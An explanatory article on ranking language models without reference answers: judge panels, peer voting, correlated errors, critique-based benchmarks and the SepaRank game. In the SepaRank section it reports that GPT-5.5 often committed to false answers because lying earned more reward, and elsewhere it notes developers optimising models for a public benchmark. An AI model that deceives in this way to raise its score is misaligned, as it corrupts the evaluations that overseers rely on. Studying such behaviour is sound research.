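OpenAI's win rate measures how often professionals prefer a model's work to a fellow professional's, while the GDPval-AA score measures how often language models prefer it to another model's. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version anchored its scale to human work. The current version instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so a score no longer shows whether a model is above or below the human level. The 66% agreement that OpenAI measured for its own grader also doesn't apply to a different panel of graders.

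Using judges from three companies reduces favouritism but may not remove it. Suppose the Claude judge picked Claude's work 60% of the time when it deserved 50%, and the other judges were neutral. Claude would then win 53% of its comparisons overall, a gain of about 23 Elo points. That is more than the gap between first and third place in late November 2026:

| Model and effort setting | GDPval-AA score | Margin of error |
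|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 1753 | ±24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1733 | ±24 |

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over each of the next four models is within their combined margins of error. The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.2 gains 77 points between its second-highest setting and its highest, while 57 points separate Claude Opus 5.5 from Qwen4 Max. Favouritism can't fully explain the order, because the panel includes no model related to Meta's Muse Wonder or Moonshot's Kimi.

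The tasks are also public, so developers can optimise their models for the benchmark. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise its GDPval results, and succeeded. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from its composite index. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, a set of longer business projects in which judges compare models' work separately on the quality of its analysis and its presentation.

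### What human-level work on these tasks means

A win rate of 50% against professionals would be a substantial achievement. It would mean that experts in the field preferred the AI's work to a professional's about half the time, on tasks that took the professional hours. But another professional had already defined each task, and graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified. OpenAI notes that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks", and the test leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, tacit knowledge or a company's own software.

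GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving the model to work out where to find data and what form the result should take. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by the data company Surge AI, gives a more recent example. A client who had moved out of her condo asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a large tax break, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. A fully specified task would have included a question about the deadline, or graders might not have looked for it.

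Win rates also count all losses equally, though an employer would care a great deal about how bad the losing work was. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and nearly half acceptable but weaker than the human's.

OpenAI's own estimate of time saved shows that a model can win many comparisons with experts without being able to replace them. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than people, in four or five minutes instead of 404. But if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result and redoes the 61% that fall short, the average task takes 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. On the same assumptions, even a 50% win rate would save just 22% of the time. These assumptions are partly too harsh, since an expert could often repair a weak draft instead of starting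 again, but they also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

Parity on GDPval also wouldn't show how capable a model is in general, because the result depends on which work the test covers. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few demanding fields. Their test covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other domains, and the best model scored 12% when they released the test in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month. At about the same time, no OpenAI model was among the top 15 entries on GDPval-AA.

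## Models ranking one another without reference answers

GDPval-AA uses a fixed panel of language models as judges, so its ranking depends on which models are on the panel. Choosing a panel is difficult when nobody knows which models to trust. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the models under test judge one another, without reference answers or a trusted judge.

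Their idea comes from everyday life. An expert and a knowledgeable amateur can both recognise a novice, so each will rank the novice below the other. Two models are too few, because when they judge each other, there is no way to tell which one to believe. With three models, each compares the other two, and the model that both others rank lower counts as the worst.

In this scheme, the judge answers the same prompts as the other models, and a program, rather than the judge, checks whose answers are closer to the judge's. The program counts identical answers for multiple choice and shared two-word sequences for summaries.

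### From triplets to a full ranking

Dhurandhar and colleagues give two ways to build a ranking from triplets. The first, greedy triplet ranking, starts with any three models, drops the worst, adds the next model, and repeats until every model has been included. The two that remain are the top two. The procedure then repeats on the dropped models to find third and fourth place, and so on. It picks first place at random from the top two and uses that model to order each later pair.

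Full triplet ranking uses every possible triplet of models, or 9,880 triplets for 40 models. Each model starts with a reputation of 1. For every pair of models, the others vote on which is better, with each vote weighted by the voter's reputation. A model's new reputation is the share of pairs it wins. The program repeats the vote with the new reputations until they hardly change, then ranks the models by reputation.

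The method works when the two better models agree with each other more than either agrees with the worst. Suppose the three accuracies, as shares of all questions, are a₁ > a₂ > a₃, and no two models ever give the same wrong answer. The two better models overlap least when the second is right wherever the first is wrong, and even then they agree on a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the questions. The worst model can agree with either of them only where both are right, which is at most a₃. Both better models will therefore vote against the worst if

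a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1

If two models can share wrong answers on up to a share m of the questions, the worst model's agreement can reach a₃ + m, and the condition becomes

a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m

These conditions guarantee success, but the method can also succeed without them. Dhurandhar and colleagues introduce it with an example in which the models have accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. These accuracies just miss the first condition, but the vote still identifies the worst model. Even if every triplet meets the condition, the greedy version can't determine which of the top two models is better.

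### One triplet with two outcomes

In this invented test of 100 questions, model A is right on 90, B on 60 and C on 40:

| Number of questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | right | right | right |
| 20 | right | right | wrong |
| 30 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Suppose first that the models never give the same wrong answer. The condition holds, since 0.4 is less than 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. Now suppose instead that B and C share a misconception, which leads them to the same wrong answer on the 30 questions that only A gets right. All three accuracies stay the same, but two of the votes change:

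| Judge | No shared wrong answers | B and C share 30 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | agrees with B on 60, C on 40: C is worst | agrees with B on 60, C on 40: C is worst |
| B | agrees with A on 60, C on 40: C is worst | agrees with A on 60, C on 70: A is worst |
| C | agrees with A on 40, B on 40: tie | agrees with A on 40, B on 70: A is worst |

In the second case, the two weaker models vote out a model that is right 90% of the time. Sharing 21 of the 30 wrong answers is enough for this to happen.

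### Early results

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested both methods on news summaries written by 40 models, including early versions of GPT-3.5. They scored each ranking by rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings, giving extra weight to the top places, and equals 1 when they match. With 3,000 prompts, full triplet ranking scored 0.89 on one dataset and 0.88 on the other. A simpler baseline, which treats the most common content across all the models' answers as the reference, scored 0.81 and 0.79.

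However, the "true" ranking in this test was based on word overlap with a reference summary. The result therefore shows that other models' summaries can replace the reference, but not that the top-ranked model wrote the best summaries. The triplet methods scored slightly higher than Prometheus-2, a model trained as a judge (0.84 against 0.81), but the gap was no larger than the variation between trials.

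The multiple-choice simulation used models of known accuracy. All the methods did badly when questions had only about two options, because models that are wrong then have to give the same wrong answer. With more options, full triplet ranking and the most-common-answer method did about equally well, and both scored 0.98 when the best model was right 90% of the time. The simulation varied only the accuracies, the number of questions and the number of options, so it didn't test what happens when models share a misconception.

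The dialogue test compared only four models, all versions of one system, on 100 prompts about moral questions. Full triplet ranking put the same models first and last as three human annotators did, but swapped the middle two. A random order would match the annotators on both first and last place one time in twelve.

Later tests on real answers were less favourable. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the rank-biased overlap between each method's ranking and the ranking by true accuracy.

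| Test | Most common answer | Greedy triplet | Full triplet | ReasonerRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Zhang and colleagues describe even the 0.61 as marginally better than guessing. They warn of a "Triplet Kangaroo Court", in which two models with the same bias outvote the third, though they didn't measure how often this happened. They also attribute the weak results to wide gaps in ability between the models. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the theory, or with Dhurandhar and colleagues' finding that wider gaps made ranking easier.

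ReasonerRank, the paper's own method, prompts each model for an answer, several steps of reasoning, supporting evidence and a conclusion. It deducts points for missing parts and adds points when each step is similar in meaning to the next and to some piece of evidence. It then uses the majority answer of the top few models as the reference and ranks every model by agreement with it.

The result depends heavily on the last step. Without it, the score for 14 models on MMLU falls from 0.83 to 0.47, well below that of the most common answer. This drop is unsurprising, since a model could get a high similarity score by repeating itself. The result also depends on how many top models set the reference. In a test with 16 models, the score ranged from 0.71 with four top models to 0.82 with seven, and finding the best number of top models requires an answer key.

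### Estimating how reliable each judge is

Full triplet ranking gives more say to judges that do well as contestants. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, replace this rule of thumb with a statistical model. They use language models that read two answers and pick the better one, and add a reliability for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

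chance that judge k prefers model i to model j = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the two models and γₖ (gamma) is the judge's reliability, which works like a question's discrimination in item response theory. If one model is 0.5 stronger than the other, a judge with a γ of 3.5 will prefer it 85% of the time, compared with 58% for a judge with a γ of 0.63 and 51% for one with a γ of 0.05.

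The analyst estimates all the strengths and reliabilities together, choosing the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. A judge gets a high reliability, γ, if its verdicts fit the ranking estimated from all the judges' verdicts. If they look random by comparison, its γ is near zero and it hardly affects the result.

As on other fitted scales, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Xu and colleagues fix them by requiring the strengths to add up to zero and the reliabilities to multiply to one. At least two models must also differ in strength, because otherwise every judge would appear to choose at random, whatever its γ.

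Reversing the ranking and making every γ negative would leave every prediction unchanged. Xu and colleagues rule this out by allowing only positive values of γ, which they treat as a convention. But if the scores are meant to measure quality, this restriction also assumes that judges tend to prefer better answers, and no number of verdicts can test that assumption.

In simulations where judges differ in reliability but the analyst treats them all alike, collecting more verdicts narrows the margins of error around a wrong ranking. Weighting the judges by reliability brought smaller gains on real data, narrowing the margins by about an eighth with 45 models and 18 judges.

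On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the weighted ranking of 20 models from 2023 had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the unweighted ranking. Both are very high, and three swaps between neighbouring models would be enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.9955. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most observers would have put it, but its lead over Anthropic's Claude-v1 was 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about ±0.21.

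Another experiment combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92, but the comparison was with the same method's ranking on the full data. The method also gave its highest reliabilities to the two judges the researchers had picked as strong beforehand. Both are Moonshot models, so they may have scored well partly because they agree with each other, although a model from another company scored nearly as high.

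The method can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because it assumes that judges make their errors independently once strengths and reliabilities are taken into account. Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. If enough judges shared a bias, they would pull the ranking towards their preferences and then get a high γ for agreeing with it.

### Favouritism and strictness

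Judges share biases, and one of the best documented is a preference for answers from their own family, meaning models from the same developer. Those answers may really be better, so the fairest test compares how different judges rank the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours other models in its family. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when asked only about overall quality, with no list of criteria.

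Self-preference bias varies by model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A panel with one judge from each company therefore won't necessarily cancel out the bias.

Judges also favour unrelated models that resemble them, so excluding a model's relatives from the panel doesn't solve the problem either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers on a separate multiple-choice test were more like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B,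 although the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured this with a Rasch model that includes a severity for each rater. The raters judged hate speech in social media comments, and a rater with lower severity calls a comment hateful more readily. All nine language models in the main comparison had lower severity than the median human. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of four of them, all among the less capable. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher severity (correlation 0.52).

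The study covers ratings of human writing, so it doesn't show how strict these models are with one another's answers. If their strictness differs there too, a model whose answers are scored one at a time can lose points because it was assigned a strict judge. Having one judge compare two answers avoids this, because the judge's strictness applies to both and cancels out.

Sachdeva and Boudol also give a reason not to treat agreement as proof of good measurement. The language models agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence, but their use of the five answer options didn't form a proper scale from mild to severe.

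### How often models make the same mistakes

Triplet voting, ReasonerRank and judge-aware ranking all treat agreement as a sign of being right. That works if models tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

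If every pair of models in the invented triplet gave the same answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, B would agree with A on 66 questions and with C on 64. Its deciding vote would still go against C, but by only two questions. At a rate above two thirds, B and C would vote A out. Some real pairs are far above that. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

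Some shared "errors" come from flawed questions or answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such cases are too rare to explain rates of 42% or 60%.

Correlated errors make a panel of judges much less informative than its size suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

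k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been.

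Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people on how two sentences relate, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity isn't the main cause, because the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. They were worth 2.0 votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, which is closer to ranking models.

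Picking judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of accepting a false claim, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. This rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, and to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26, their average across families. Replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims would help more than switching families, lowering the rate to 6.3% even if the correlation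 stayed at 0.36.

Their measurements on 15 open-weight models support the same conclusion. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one kind, pairs of models from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). With the other, pairs from different families did so slightly more often (8.9% against 8.4%).

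Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses errors that the models make consistently, such as accepting only the false claim, so it gives a lower bound on shared error.

Errors also seem to become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also shared more errors. This fits the idea that similar data and methods give models similar weaknesses, although neither study isolated the cause.

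A ranking based on agreement can be stable and still be wrong. In *League of LLMs*, by Guo, Xie and colleagues, eight models evaluated one another in mathematics and programming, and the top places in the ranking were 70.7% consistent. That figure measures repeatability, and models with the same blind spots could repeatedly produce the same wrong ranking.

Peer judgement is most useful for finding clearly weak models and least useful for measuring the best model's lead. When Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. The best model's lead consists of questions that it gets right and its rivals get wrong, and its rivals would mark it down on those questions.

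## Models setting questions for one another

A weaker model can't recognise the correct answer to a question it would have got wrong itself, and people may soon be in the same position. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, verify a model's answer, or assess a long solution as a whole. They also can't judge how difficult a question is, since it may look hard only because it is ambiguous or impossible.

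Mathematics is probably the field closest to this point. Marro and colleagues note that a FrontierMath problem can take an expert hours or days, yet by December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31% of the hardest tier.

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, solve part of the problem. Marro and colleagues object that many tasks can't be put into formal terms, and that the formal statement may be wrong. They also argue that if a proof is too long for people to read, we have to trust the AI that wrote it. This last objection is weak because the checker is a separate program, so we would have to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem.

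### Correct until someone shows an error

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking relies on one alleged mistake being much easier to check than a whole solution. A mathematician who could never certify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a counterexample refutes one of its lemmas. The method therefore counts an answer as correct if no critic can show a valid error in it within a fixed budget.

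Each round involves two models, an author and an answerer. The author writes a question and answers it. The answerer may challenge that answer or argue that the question is ill-posed, and the organisers drop the question if the challenge succeeds. This keeps authors from asking questions they can't answer.

The answerer then gives its own answer or admits failure. If the author accepts the answer, the answerer wins. Otherwise the author must name a specific error, and the two models debate it for up to five turns each. All the other models then vote on whether the error is real. A unanimous verdict stands. If they disagree, a person rules only on the alleged error and doesn't have to certify the rest of the answer.

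As long as adjudicators never uphold a false claim, a successful critique proves that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain a mistake its critics missed.

To turn the outcomes into scores, Marro and colleagues extend the Rasch model by splitting a question's difficulty into two parts:

chance that the answerer wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β (beta) is the answerer's strength, α (alpha) is the author's strength, and δ (delta) is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If β is 3 and α is 1, the answerer has an 82% chance of winning on a question with a δ of 0.5 and a 50% chance on one with a δ of 2. The analyst estimates all three from the record of wins and losses, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty.

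A model's strength as a question author combines its ability to write hard questions with its ability to spot errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues warn against treating this strength as a measure of capability outside the game, and they use β to rank the models.

### Eight models in three tiers

In the experiment, eight models were each asked for one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 questions in total. The four strongest models each produced a valid question in every field, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8. Overall, 271 questions were valid, and the models made 1,897 attempts to answer them. Human adjudication, including preliminary work, took about 90 hours.

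The models' strengths had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for school students. A high correlation was easy to achieve because the eight models were very unequal. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale scored between 89% and 96% on AIME. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o scored between 7% and 20%, and GPT-3.5 scored 6%. A method that sorted the models into these three tiers and then ordered them at random within each tier would average a rank correlation of 0.83.

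The top four were not separated in any useful sense:

| Model | Failures in 227 attempts | Failures on GPT-5.2's 44 questions | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | did not answer its own | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 4 | 3 | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 | 95.0% |

GPT-5.2 failed least often, but it didn't have to answer its own questions, which caused 15 of the 19 failures. On those questions, DeepSeek and Gemini differ by only four failures, which could easily be chance. AIME scores don't settle the order either, because three of the four models are within a point of one another.

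Marro and colleagues also tested whether strengths estimated from some of the questions could predict outcomes on the others. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the answerer wins. A simpler rule predicts that the answerer wins unless one of the four weaker models faces a question by one of the four stronger ones. Based on the published win rates, this rule is right 91.5% of the time, though it was chosen after seeing the results. Knowing which half of the field a model belongs to therefore accounts for nearly all the predictive success.

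### How much the adjudicators had to decide

People decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes. In 1,201 of the answerers' 1,226 wins, the model that had written the question accepted the answer, so it was the only critic. Acceptance by GPT-3.5 or Phi-4 isn't much of a test of an answer.

GPT-3.5 did better as an adjudicator, matching the human verdict on 57 of 61 claims (93%). Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could also supervise models much stronger than themselves.

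Whether 93% is good depends on how often a judge would agree by always giving the same verdict. The final verdict upheld about 96% of the authors' 618 critiques of answers, so a judge that upheld everything without reading it would have looked excellent on the full set. The 61 claims were harder, because claims went to people only when the models' verdicts differed. Subtracting the other outcomes from the published totals suggests that people upheld about 27 of the critiques that reached them and rejected about 15. A judge that always upheld critiques would match people on 64% of these. Even if people upheld all 17 of the remaining claims, which concerned the authors' own questions and answers, the figure would rise only to about 75%, still well below 93%, so GPT-3.5's verdicts did carry information.

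Judging may not have required much mathematics, though. Judges were told to treat a critique as confirmed if the answerer conceded or fixed the problem during the debate, so they could often find the right verdict by noticing which model gave in. GPT-3.5 agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-5.2 (90%) or DeepSeek (87%) did, but its agreement fell to 74% when judges had to choose a more detailed verdict, such as whether an error was real but trivial.

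Relying on concessions is reasonable when the models debate honestly and recognize their own mistakes. It would fail if a strong model talked its opponent into conceding an error that wasn't there, or defended a wrong answer so well that no one upheld the critique. The unanimous verdicts can also be wrong, because judges often make the same errors and no person reviews the cases on which they all agree.

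The ranking of answerers stayed the same when GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators. This is weak evidence of reliability, because people had decided only a small share of the outcomes and the replacement could affect only those.

### Duels that a computer can check

Other researchers avoid debates by using only questions that a program can check. They base their tests on the mathematical duels of Renaissance Italy. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

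*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) had ten models set one another puzzles written as short Python programs. The solver has to find an input that makes the program return "true", so anyone can check an answer by running the program. A model that can't solve its own puzzle loses the round, and even the strongest models often lost this way. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) earlier proposed a similar tournament of verifiable tasks.

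In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt one another's. Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model and so didn't help to separate them. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems and the final score gives writing and solving equal weight. With a different weighting, GPT-5.4 could have won. GPT-5.4 also served as the verifier, so a contestant helped decide the answer key by ruling on problems where any solver's answer differed from the problem author's.

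Even when answers are checked automatically, the model that sets a question can win through information rather than ability. For example, it could multiply two large prime numbers and set the product as a factoring problem. It already has the factors and can prove they are correct, while an equally capable opponent has no practical way to find them.

### SepaRank: rewarding disagreement

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called SepaRank, designed to remove this incentive and work without a judge. One model, the proposer, asks a yes/no question and commits to an answer that the others can't see. Five other models, the solvers, each state a probability that the committed answer is "yes".

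The proposer earns more the further apart these probabilities are. A summary of the paper by arxiviq, in *measuring intelligence beyond human*, gives the reward as four times their variance:

proposer's reward = 4 × average of (p − mean p)²

solver's loss = (p − y)²

Here p is a solver's stated probability, and y is 1 if the committed answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Multiplying by four makes the largest possible reward 1, which is reached when half the solvers are certain of "yes" and half of "no".

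One question from the experiments was whether −2^2^3 equals −256 in standard notation. It does, because 2^3 is 8 and 2^8 is 256, but a solver who works from left to right will get something else. Suppose that five solvers gave these probabilities:

| Solver | Probability of "yes" | Loss if the committed answer is "yes" | Loss if it is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
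| C | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

The mean probability is 0.60. The squared distances from it are 0.1225, 0.09, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.3025, and their average is 0.129, so the proposer's reward is 0.52. The reward is the same whether the proposer committed to the true answer or the false one, because it doesn't depend on y.

Suppose the proposer asks, "Am I thinking of an even number?" A solver with no information loses 0.25 by stating 0.5, whatever the answer. If it states 0.9, it loses 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, an average of 0.41. Unjustified confidence increases the expected squared error, so every sensible solver will state 0.5. Their probabilities are then identical, and the proposer earns nothing. The same reasoning applies to the prime-number puzzle if the proposer turns it into a yes/no question about the factors.

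This protection depends on solvers stating a probability near 0.5 when they don't know the answer. If four of them state 0.5 and an overconfident one states 0.9, the proposer earns 0.10 for a question that tests no ability. Some of the models were overconfident in this way. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* reports that GPT-4o mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time and had an average loss of 0.388, worse than if it had always stated 0.5.

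A proposer can also inflate the spread by joining many small questions into one. If a strong solver gets each part right 99% of the time and a weaker one 90% of the time, their chances of getting all 20 parts of a question right are 82% and 12%, assuming the parts are independent. The size of a SepaRank lead therefore depends on the form of the questions as well as on ability. The team accepts joining questions as a legitimate way to make them harder, and didn't see any model do it.

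### What false answers earned

In the experiment, 11 models played ten games of 20 rounds in each of two versions. In one version the proposers wrote Python programs that return 0 or 1, and in the other they wrote questions in ordinary language. In each round, the organisers standardised every model's reward as a proposer and its average loss as a solver, and weighted the two equally.

Arxiviq reports that GPT-5.5 won the program games with a total of 12.9 (margin of error ±1.5), followed by GPT-5.4 with 9.7 (±1.8) and Qwen3.7-Max with 3.3 (±2.8). Unlike Marro and colleagues' experiment, these games separated the leading models. When the questions were in ordinary language, however, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 was well within the noise.

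It is less clear what GPT-5.5 was better at. In the program games, the organisers could run each program to check whether the proposer had committed to the true output. Proposers committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times the reward of true ones. GPT-5.5 made false commitments most often, at 41%. It reused the same template for both true and false commitments.

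False commitments probably help the proposer because solvers can see the history of the game. Some solvers work out what the program returns and give that as their answer, trusting that the proposer committed to it. Others suspect a lie and give the opposite answer. The two groups therefore disagree even if they all understand the program perfectly.

If false commitments earned equally skilled proposers 2.4 times as much reward as true ones, lying 41% of the time would raise a proposer's average reward by 57%. The true effect may be smaller, because GPT-5.5 alone made more than a quarter of the false commitments and its puzzles may have been better anyway. Some false commitments by weaker models may also have been honest mistakes about what their programs would do.

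Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest loss as a solver but came only fifth in the program games because it cooperated as a proposer. It committed to the true output 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the calculation. The solvers mostly agreed on the answers, so Claude earned little as a proposer. A model shouldn't rank lower in general capability for writing clear code.

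Anticipating a liar arguably takes intelligence. The team expects that separating other models requires understanding their abilities and intentions, and that skill at this correlates with general ability. Some solvers reasoned well about their opponents. When the organisers let solvers see who had asked a question, Kimi K2.7 noticed that one proposer kept committing to "yes" on questions about the current year, whatever the truth. Qwen3.7-Max responded to an erratic proposer by stating a probability of 0.5, which is the right defence.

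But training can change a model's willingness to deceive without changing its ability. SepaRank's score combines that willingness with puzzle-writing, problem-solving and calibration. In the program games, the organisers already know the program's real output, so they could remove much of the incentive to deceive by scoring solvers against it. Open-ended questions, for which a game without a judge is most needed, have no such check.

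Some questions separated models without testing ability. One asked whether the solver's player name was among five listed names. Solvers who took it literally gave different answers, each correct for that solver. Copying also meant that later rounds added less new evidence than their number suggests. Arxiviq reports that duplicates in the ordinary-language games rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

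### Validating new tests against old ones

SepaRank's scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks. Like Marro and colleagues' figure of 0.85, this is evidence of convergent validity. It's a sensible first check, because a new measure should agree with existing ones over the range they cover.

But both teams want to measure models beyond that range. AIME and the other benchmarks have answer keys because people could still write and verify their questions, so agreement with them doesn't show that the new methods will work once people can't. On today's questions, an author that accepts a frontier model's answer is usually right to do so. On questions at the limit of every model's ability, wrong answers would be common, and authors might accept those too.

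Even within the old range, a high correlation is weak evidence of how the leading models rank. With 11 models, reversing the order of the top three would still leave a rank correlation of 0.96. A correlation of 0.94 from such a small sample is also compatible with a true value from about 0.77 to 0.99. Among single benchmarks, the correlation was highest with WinoGrande (0.95), an old test of common sense, and only 0.70 with AIME. This pattern is consistent with a method that separates old, weak models from new, strong ones better than it ranks the strongest.

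Several correlations also don't count as several pieces of evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that three tests built from the same materials don't provide independent support for a conclusion. Marro and colleagues report correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82 with three benchmarks, but all three are mathematics contests from 2025. SepaRank's comparison covers more subjects, but scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so almost anything that favours newer and larger models will correlate with most of them.

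Researchers can also present a low correlation as a success, by saying that their method measures something new. If they treat a high correlation as evidence that the method is valid, no correlation can count against it. Ratings in *The Token Games* had a correlation of 0.58 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.63 with GPQA Diamond, two difficult question sets. Henniger and Poesia say the correlations aren't higher because the older tests don't measure the ability to create good puzzles. Results for solving alone support this explanation, with correlations of about 0.75. But noise would also lower the correlations, and each model played only 18 duels.

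A stronger test would run Critique-Resilient Benchmarking on problems with known solutions, hide those solutions from all participants, and use critics much weaker than the answerers. It would then count how many wrong answers survive critique. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and people is a partial version of this test, but it measured agreement with human verdicts rather than known answers, and the people were allowed to use language models for help.

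### Difficulty from the shortest description

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo proposed C-test ONE, a different way to examine models stronger than the examiner. A language model invents a rule, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The examinee is given the start of the series (Italy, Slovenia, Croatia and so on) and has to supply the next five terms, which the examiner already has from the rule.

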